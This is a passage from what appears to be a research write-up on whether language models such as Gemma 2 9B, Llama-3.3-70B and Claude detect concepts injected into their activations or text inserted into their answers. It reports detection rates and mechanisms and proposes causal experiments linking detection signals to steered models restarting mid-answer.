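They also found no small circuit when they looked for a mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the five most important heads in any layer changed detection by less than 3 per cent. Instead, the layers after the injection turned the disturbance toward one shared direction. Its average cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41, without a jump at any layer. Adding the predicted end result at layer 41 gave the same probability of detection as the full injection (0.50), while adding the original vector there gave 0.33. A model can therefore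 have a reliable, causally effective detector that can't be identified by listing special components.

### Noticing on request and correcting unasked

These experiments make it more plausible that steering Llama-3.3-70B could trigger an internal signal separate from the off-topic text that steering produces. They don't show that such a signal causes a restart. The gates in Gemma affect the choice between "Yes" and "No" after a question. A model halfway through an explanation of probability isn't making that choice, so the carriers would have to lead to "Wait, I made a mistake" by another route.

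Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. When Macar and colleagues left out the explanation of injected thoughts and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models they tested detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. Macar and colleagues also cite work by Pearson-Vogel and co-authors, in which giving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. A steered model that is explaining how to fold a sheet is given no such information. Llama 3 70B, which is closely related to the model that restarts, reported only 1.7 per cent of injections before Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained it.

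Noticing an injection and disowning text also seem to be different abilities. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's answer, the model called it an accident in the next turn. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. This behavior is closer to a consistency check, since it relates what the model wrote to its earlier state. But the effect was strongest when the concept was injected at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts.

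Macar and colleagues trained a vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised the detection of injected concepts by about 75 points. But the same vector reduced how often the model recognized text that someone else had put into its answers, from 36.3 to 16.1 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the vector makes the model more assertive, so that it claims any text as its own.

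A direct test of the link would reset the carriers found with the explicit question to their unsteered values while the steered model continues a prefilled off-topic opening. If the carriers help trigger restarts, restarts should become rarer under steering and stay as frequent without it. The reverse experiment would remove the 26 latents from Llama-3.3-70B, inject a concept, and ask the model whether it notices anything.
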